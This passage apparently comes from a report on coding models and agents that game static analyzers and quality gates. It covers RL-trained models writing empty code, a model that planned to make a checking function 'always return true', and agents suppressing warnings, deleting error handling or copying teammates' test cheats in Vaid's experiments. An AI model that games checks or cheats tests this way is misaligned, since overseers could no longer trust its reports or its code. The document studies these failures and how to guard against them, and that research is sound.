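Programmers game metrics to earn a bonus, avoid a bad review or get a chore out of the way. Reinforcement learning produces some of the same edits without any of these motives. The distinction between deliberate gaming and misdirected effort is therefore hard to apply to models trained this way. A programmer who has misunderstood a metric can stop making such edits once someone explains it, but an explanation doesn't change which answers training rewards.

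Training also produces many more variants than a person would write. One pass through Ouyang and colleagues' 1,438 training problems, with eight answers to each, yields about 11,500 programs. A student wouldn't have time to try that many versions of an assignment, and a developer who submitted an empty file would have to explain it to a colleague. A useless answer in training uses only a little computing time, and nobody may ever read it.

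Empty code appears in these experiments but not in the accounts from companies, perhaps because employees know that their software has to work, even if their bonus depends only on the number of warnings. In training, that requirement applies only if someone includes it in the reward.

A model can miss some tricks even after many attempts, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes writes. A comment that switches off a Pylint or MyPy warning would raise the reward if the analyzer obeyed it. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues report finding such comments or blocking them. Programmers seldom need them in short exercises, so a model may rarely produce one by chance. A model would discover them more easily when working on larger projects, because they are common in the code of that kind that models learn from.

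These results may not describe the AI systems that companies use. Apart from Kadam's Gemma models, the models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and most tasks were short problems with ready-made tests. Rewarding a model only for its analyzer score is also artificial, and researchers often do it to show why a combined reward is needed. None of these experiments shows what rewards commercial developers use.

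The smallest models lost the most correctness, so stronger models may be less likely to produce empty code. But stronger models may also find ways around the tests meant to prevent empty code. Kadam cites a case in which one of the most capable models of its time, during training, planned to change a checking function so that it would "always return true". A combined reward would have given that program credit for correctness, and a static analyzer might have found nothing wrong with it.

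## Coding agents told to satisfy an analyzer or a quality gate

Most companies use models that others have trained. They turn a model into a coding agent by giving it tools for editing files and running programs, and one of those tools can be a static analyzer. The agent then receives warnings while it works, as a programmer does under a quality gate, and can keep editing until its code passes. This process doesn't change the model's weights, so any shortcut must come from the model's earlier training or from the instructions and code it is given.

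### How an agent responds to a warning

The usual loop has five steps:

1. The model writes or edits some code.
2. An analyzer scans the code and lists its warnings.
3. A control program adds the warnings to the model's next prompt.
4. The model edits the code again.
5. The control program checks the new version, for instance by running tests, and keeps or discards it.

The loop ends when no warnings remain or the agent has used up its budget of steps. Suppose the agent is working on this invented Python function, which reads a program's settings from a file:

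```python
def load_settings(path):
    try:
        with open(path, encoding="utf-8") as file:
            return json.load(file)
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

Pylint warns that the function catches every kind of error, so a damaged file looks the same as a missing one. The agent can make this warning disappear in at least four ways:

| Edit | Effect on the program | What would reveal a shortcut |
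|---|---|---|
| Fix: catch only the "file not found" error | A damaged file now causes a visible error | |
| Suppress: add a comment that silences Pylint | None | A count of new suppressions |
| Delete: remove the error handling | The program crashes if the file is missing | A test without a settings file |
| Reconfigure: switch the rule off for the project | None, but Pylint stops checking every other file too | A comparison of the old and new Pylint settings |

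The warning disappears from the next scan in all four cases. If the project has no test for a missing file, all four versions also pass the tests.

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) ran a simple version of this loop on 470 Python tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returned one program at a time and could not change the analyzers' settings. Each security warning added 10 to 30 points to the program's total, depending on severity, and each Pylint message added 3. The loop kept a new version if its total was no higher than the old one's, unless the new version broke a working program.

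When the model received all its warnings at once, the share of programs with a style warning fell from 84% to 12% over ten rounds, and the share with a security warning fell from 45% to 14%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 38% to 48%, but the feedback also listed which tests had failed, so that gain can't be attributed to the analyzers alone.

The test requirement has no effect when the old and new versions both fail, because the loop then keeps the one with the lower total. More than 60% of the first attempts failed their tests, so on most tasks the loop could begin by improving the score of a program that didn't work.

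One of the paper's own examples shows a misguided repair. The program counts the rows in a database table, and an analyzer warned that an attacker could insert commands through the table's name. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

Placeholders are the standard defence when a program inserts a value into a query. But SQLite, the database in this example, doesn't accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new query always fails. Blyth and colleagues count the warning as resolved. The model's change looks like misdirected effort, because it applied a standard repair where that repair can't work.

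### Analyzer feedback against extra attempts

A loop that feeds warnings back to the model calls it several times, so it has an advantage over a single attempt even if the warnings are useless. Kadam removed most of this advantage by comparing the loop with a baseline that could also make four calls. The loop gave the model up to three warnings per round, starting with security, and kept a revision only if it passed the public example tests and had fewer warnings. The baseline generated four separate programs, discarded those that failed the public tests, and chose the one with the least serious warnings.

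The table shows maintainability issues per 1,000 lines and ratings by an AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on a scale of 1 to 5:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues, one attempt | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Issues, best of four | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Issues, analyzer loop | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |
| Rating, one attempt | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
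| Rating, best of four | 4.73 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Rating, analyzer loop | 4.53 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as the best of four attempts, and did the same with nine other models. But the judge rated the loop's code lower for all four models in the table. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, rated it clearly lower for three. Human raters scored it 0.14 points lower on average, which is within the margin of error, so people may not notice the difference.

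The loop probably didn't make the code worse. The judge rated its code about 0.2 points higher than a single attempt on three models and 0.1 lower on the fourth. Choosing among four attempts raised the rating more, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, even though it removed less than 30% of the issues and the loop removed over 60%. Most of the warnings that the loop cleared therefore seem to have had little effect on the rating. Cognitive complexity, which the loop didn't try to reduce, was clearly better than with the four-attempt method on one model and clearly worse on another.

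Security results followed the same pattern. With Claude Opus 5.5, 14% of the loop's programs had a security warning, compared with 31% of the rival's. In a separate set of tasks that attacked the programs, 61.5% of the loop's programs worked and withstood the attacks, compared with 60.5% of the rival's. On those tasks, none of the four models showed a clear difference between the loop and the rival.

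The two methods did not use exactly equal computing power, because the loop could stop early. Kadam estimates that the methods with repeated revisions used about 60% of their allowance on average. The comparison shows that a model gains more from choosing among fresh attempts than from repairing one attempt warning by warning. It does not show that analyzers are useless, because the method that made fresh attempts also used the analyzers to choose its best program.

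Simply asking for better code did worse than either method. In single-call runs, an instruction to write high-quality code raised maintainability issues by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines on every model and made the programs 9% to 14% longer.

### When the loop breaks working code

The effect on correctness depends on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, the loop lowered the share that Claude Opus 5.5 solved from 96% to 90%. The share fell from 96% to 86% for the larger Gemma model and from 89% to 84% for the smaller one, but rose from 81% to 85% for gpt-oss-120b, which started lowest. Every revision had to pass the public examples, but HumanEval+ has many more hidden tests, so an edit could break a case that the examples didn't cover.

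On problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, the loop made no clear difference to any model's score. The margin of error was about six points, so a small loss could have gone undetected, but not one as large as the larger Gemma model's ten-point loss on HumanEval+.

Kadam suggests two explanations for the disagreement. HumanEval+ is old enough that the models may have seen its solutions in training, and revising a remembered answer could spoil it. Alternatively, a model that already solves 96% of the problems has much more room to get worse than to improve. The results don't show which explanation is right, but both suggest that the large losses are partly specific to HumanEval+.

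In a third test, DeepSWE, agents make changes in whole code repositories. The loop clearly lowered Claude Opus 5.5's success rate, from 75% to 66%, but didn't clearly change the other three models' results. Planning first, self-criticism and looking up examples also hurt Claude Opus 5.5's performance on these tasks, so the extra steps, rather than the analyzer, may have caused the drop.

### Fixes that pass the scan but not the review

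Human review is the more important check, since people have to maintain the code. Kadam cites a user study of the repair system CORE, in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied the analyzer CodeQL. CORE uses one model to write candidate fixes and another to rank them, as Blyth and colleagues describe. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

Code can also pass a scan after a model deletes a defensive check. In another experiment that Kadam cites, a model repeatedly revised programs, and some of the revisions made them less secure in ways that were hard to see. Adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of such hidden damage from 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyzer's rules were meant to detect dangerous code, and they missed the removal of defensive checks. In the third edit in the table for the settings function, the agent makes the same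 kind of change by deleting the error handling.

Reviewers judge agents' everyday work more favorably. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), open-source projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests that people had created with Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of pull requests created without it. Projects rejected the others mostly for reasons such as their size or a competing solution. But a person had judged each of these changes worth submitting, whereas CORE's reviewers saw whatever had passed the scan.

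### Suppression as a designed option

Some agents are supposed to silence warnings. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a system that first decides whether a SonarQube warning is a false alarm by checking whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix would break something. A second agent then repairs real problems and suppresses false alarms, usually by adding the comment "NOSONAR" to the line.

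In one false alarm, SonarQube flagged a field as unused. The rule's documented fix is to delete such fields, but code generated by an outside library used this one. Suppressing the warning was the right response because deleting the field would have broken the program.

Joos and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using GPT-4.1 mini. After each edit, the system built the project, scanned it again and ran its tests. It classified 304 warnings as false alarms and suppressed 303 of them. For 665 of the 696 warnings it considered real, it produced repairs that passed all three checks.

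One of the researchers inspected 291 of the results by hand. The system had called 100 of those warnings false alarms, correctly in 81 cases. If the same share held for all 304 warnings it called false alarms, it would have silenced about 58 real problems. That estimate is rough because the sample took one warning from each rule, which gives rare rules too much weight. For comparison, Liargkovas and colleagues classified about 30% of Java programmers' suppressions as hiding a correct warning about an unfixed problem.

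The repairs were more reliable than CORE's. Of 178 inspected repairs that had passed the checks, only eight were wrong, though the inspector was evaluating his own team's system. Building and testing the project probably caught many bad fixes that an analyzer alone would have missed.

The agents in *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used suppression even more heavily. The system adds type checking to old JavaScript programs with the checker from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. On two private codebases totaling 81,000 lines, the checker initially reported 633 errors. Ten agents working in parallel reduced that to zero in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had previously taken an experienced developer a full day. They also inserted about 409 suppression comments, of which Pohle considers 383 necessary and 26 avoidable.

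The suppressions were planned, because the agents were not allowed to change how the program behaved and many errors can't be fixed without doing so. If an error was a real bug, the agent marked it for a person to review. Otherwise, it explained why the code was valid. The suppression comments also use a TypeScript command that causes an error when there is nothing left to suppress, so they can't remain unnoticed like the useless Pylint comments that Hu and colleagues found.

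None of this is metric gaming as long as everyone knows what the zero means. But the documentation is in the code, so a manager who saw only the dashboard's error count fall from 633 to zero could easily believe that the agents had fixed 633 errors.

Agents also weaken type checks in ordinary programming work. In TypeScript projects, they use the catch-all type "any" and other constructs that tell the checker to ignore a problem more often than human programmers do. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the agents were trying to pass a gate, because "any" can also be a placeholder in a first draft or the only accurate type for unpredictable data.

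### Verbose code without a target

Long, repetitive code from an agent isn't evidence of padding either. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems with a total of 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code. It received no quality scores and had no target for length or complexity.

The researchers measured verbosity as the share of lines that were duplicated or matched one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. They also measured "erosion", the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function has a mass:

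mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Across 15 models, verbosity rose during 75.5% of attempts. Erosion, the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, rose during 77%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 extended a program's main function from 38 to 240 lines by writing nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of moving the repeated logic into a separate function.

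The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and twice as eroded. Part of the difference in verbosity may come from the measure, because Orlanski and colleagues designed its patterns partly around waste they had seen in agents' code. The erosion measure doesn't have this problem. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per stage as it did per sampled change in the open-source projects, but this comparison is less informative because a stage adds a whole feature, while a change may be a few lines.

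Kadam cites a study that found a similar pattern in GitHub projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. Development sped up only temporarily, but static-analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. Across the 13 models in Kadam's tests, however, the stronger ones, which solved more DeepSWE tasks, also had much less erosion on SlopCodeBench.

Verbose code can improve a score by accident, because extra clean lines lower SonarQube's technical-debt ratio. Duplication limits would catch some of this code, but not code that is long without being repetitive.

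In tests with three models, telling the agents which wasteful patterns to avoid at first reduced verbosity by roughly a third, but in most cases the code still deteriorated as the program grew. The share of stages that passed every test fell by 2.4 percentage points on average.

An erosion target would be easy to game. A program with a single 100-line function of complexity 19 has an erosion of 100%. Splitting that function in the middle gives two 50-line functions with a complexity of 10 each, and erosion drops to zero. The SlopCodeBench agents had no reason to do this because they weren't told about the measure.

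### Why agents might copy people's shortcuts

Language models learn the shortcuts from human code, which contains plenty of suppression comments and padded functions. But agents use "any" more often than people do and write code that is twice as eroded, so they can't only be imitating the average programmer.

Examples that an agent sees while working may influence it more than those in its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The experiments used tests, not code metrics, so they are only indirect evidence about gaming metrics. But a repository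 full of reviewer-approved suppressions also gives an agent accepted examples to follow.

Pressure to finish could also cause gaming. Agents have a limited number of steps, and CodeCureAgent's prompt strongly urges the agent to produce a fix when five or fewer remain. If this pressure led to gaming, the agent should have silenced the warnings it couldn't repair. Instead, it ended 31 cases without an acceptable repair, although a single comment suppressing the warning would almost certainly have passed the build, the scan and the tests. The agent had been told to fix those warnings, and it seems to have followed that instruction.

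A manager who needs an A from SonarQube can ask an agent to get it, which gives the agent a reason to raise the score even if it had none of its own. The wording of the request may be enough to make the agent cheat. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A quality gate sets much the same condition for accepting code.

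Agents also let managers take shortcuts with less effort. Writing enough filler to improve a large project's debt ratio would take a programmer weeks, but an agent could do it in an afternoon. Reviewers would still notice the filler, but hundreds of suppressed warnings with plausible explanations would be harder to catch, because someone would have to check each one. This seems the strongest argument for transfer, since it relies on motives that managers are already known to have.

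### Why agents might behave better

Agents have no salary, promotion or job to lose, which removes the reason for much of what employees did at Microsoft and Amazon, where people ran up token counts to avoid looking idle. But agents still make the same kinds of edits. The SlopCodeBench agents wrote bloated code without any reward, and models trained on analyzer scores produced empty programs.

Coding agents also reduce the incentive to game an analyzer to avoid tedious repairs. A programmer may suppress a warning because repairing it would take an hour. CodeCureAgent took about four minutes and cost about three cents per warning, so a team that uses it has much less to gain from suppressing real problems. Its 665 successful repairs are the strongest evidence here for this argument.

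But these were mostly small, local problems, and only 36 of the 1,000 edits affected more than one file. In SlopCodeBench, the agents usually kept adding to the existing code when it needed a better design. Like the developers in Besker and colleagues' survey who had a few spare hours a week, an agent can clear many small warnings and leave the large problems alone, but it works much faster.

The last argument, that agents obey explicit bans, is true of some models but not others. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the ban, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model tested was far more likely to cheat after seeing such an example, despite the same ban. The task may also matter, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

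A team can enforce a ban on suppressions without relying on the agent to obey it, by keeping the analyzer's settings where the agent can't edit them and having the build system reject any change that adds a suppression. But for false alarms, a total ban could do more harm than good. An agent that isn't allowed to suppress the warning about the "unused" field can satisfy SonarQube only by changing code that works. Requiring a person to approve each suppression would avoid this, but by Joos and colleagues' figures, that person would have to examine about 300 of every 1,000 warnings.
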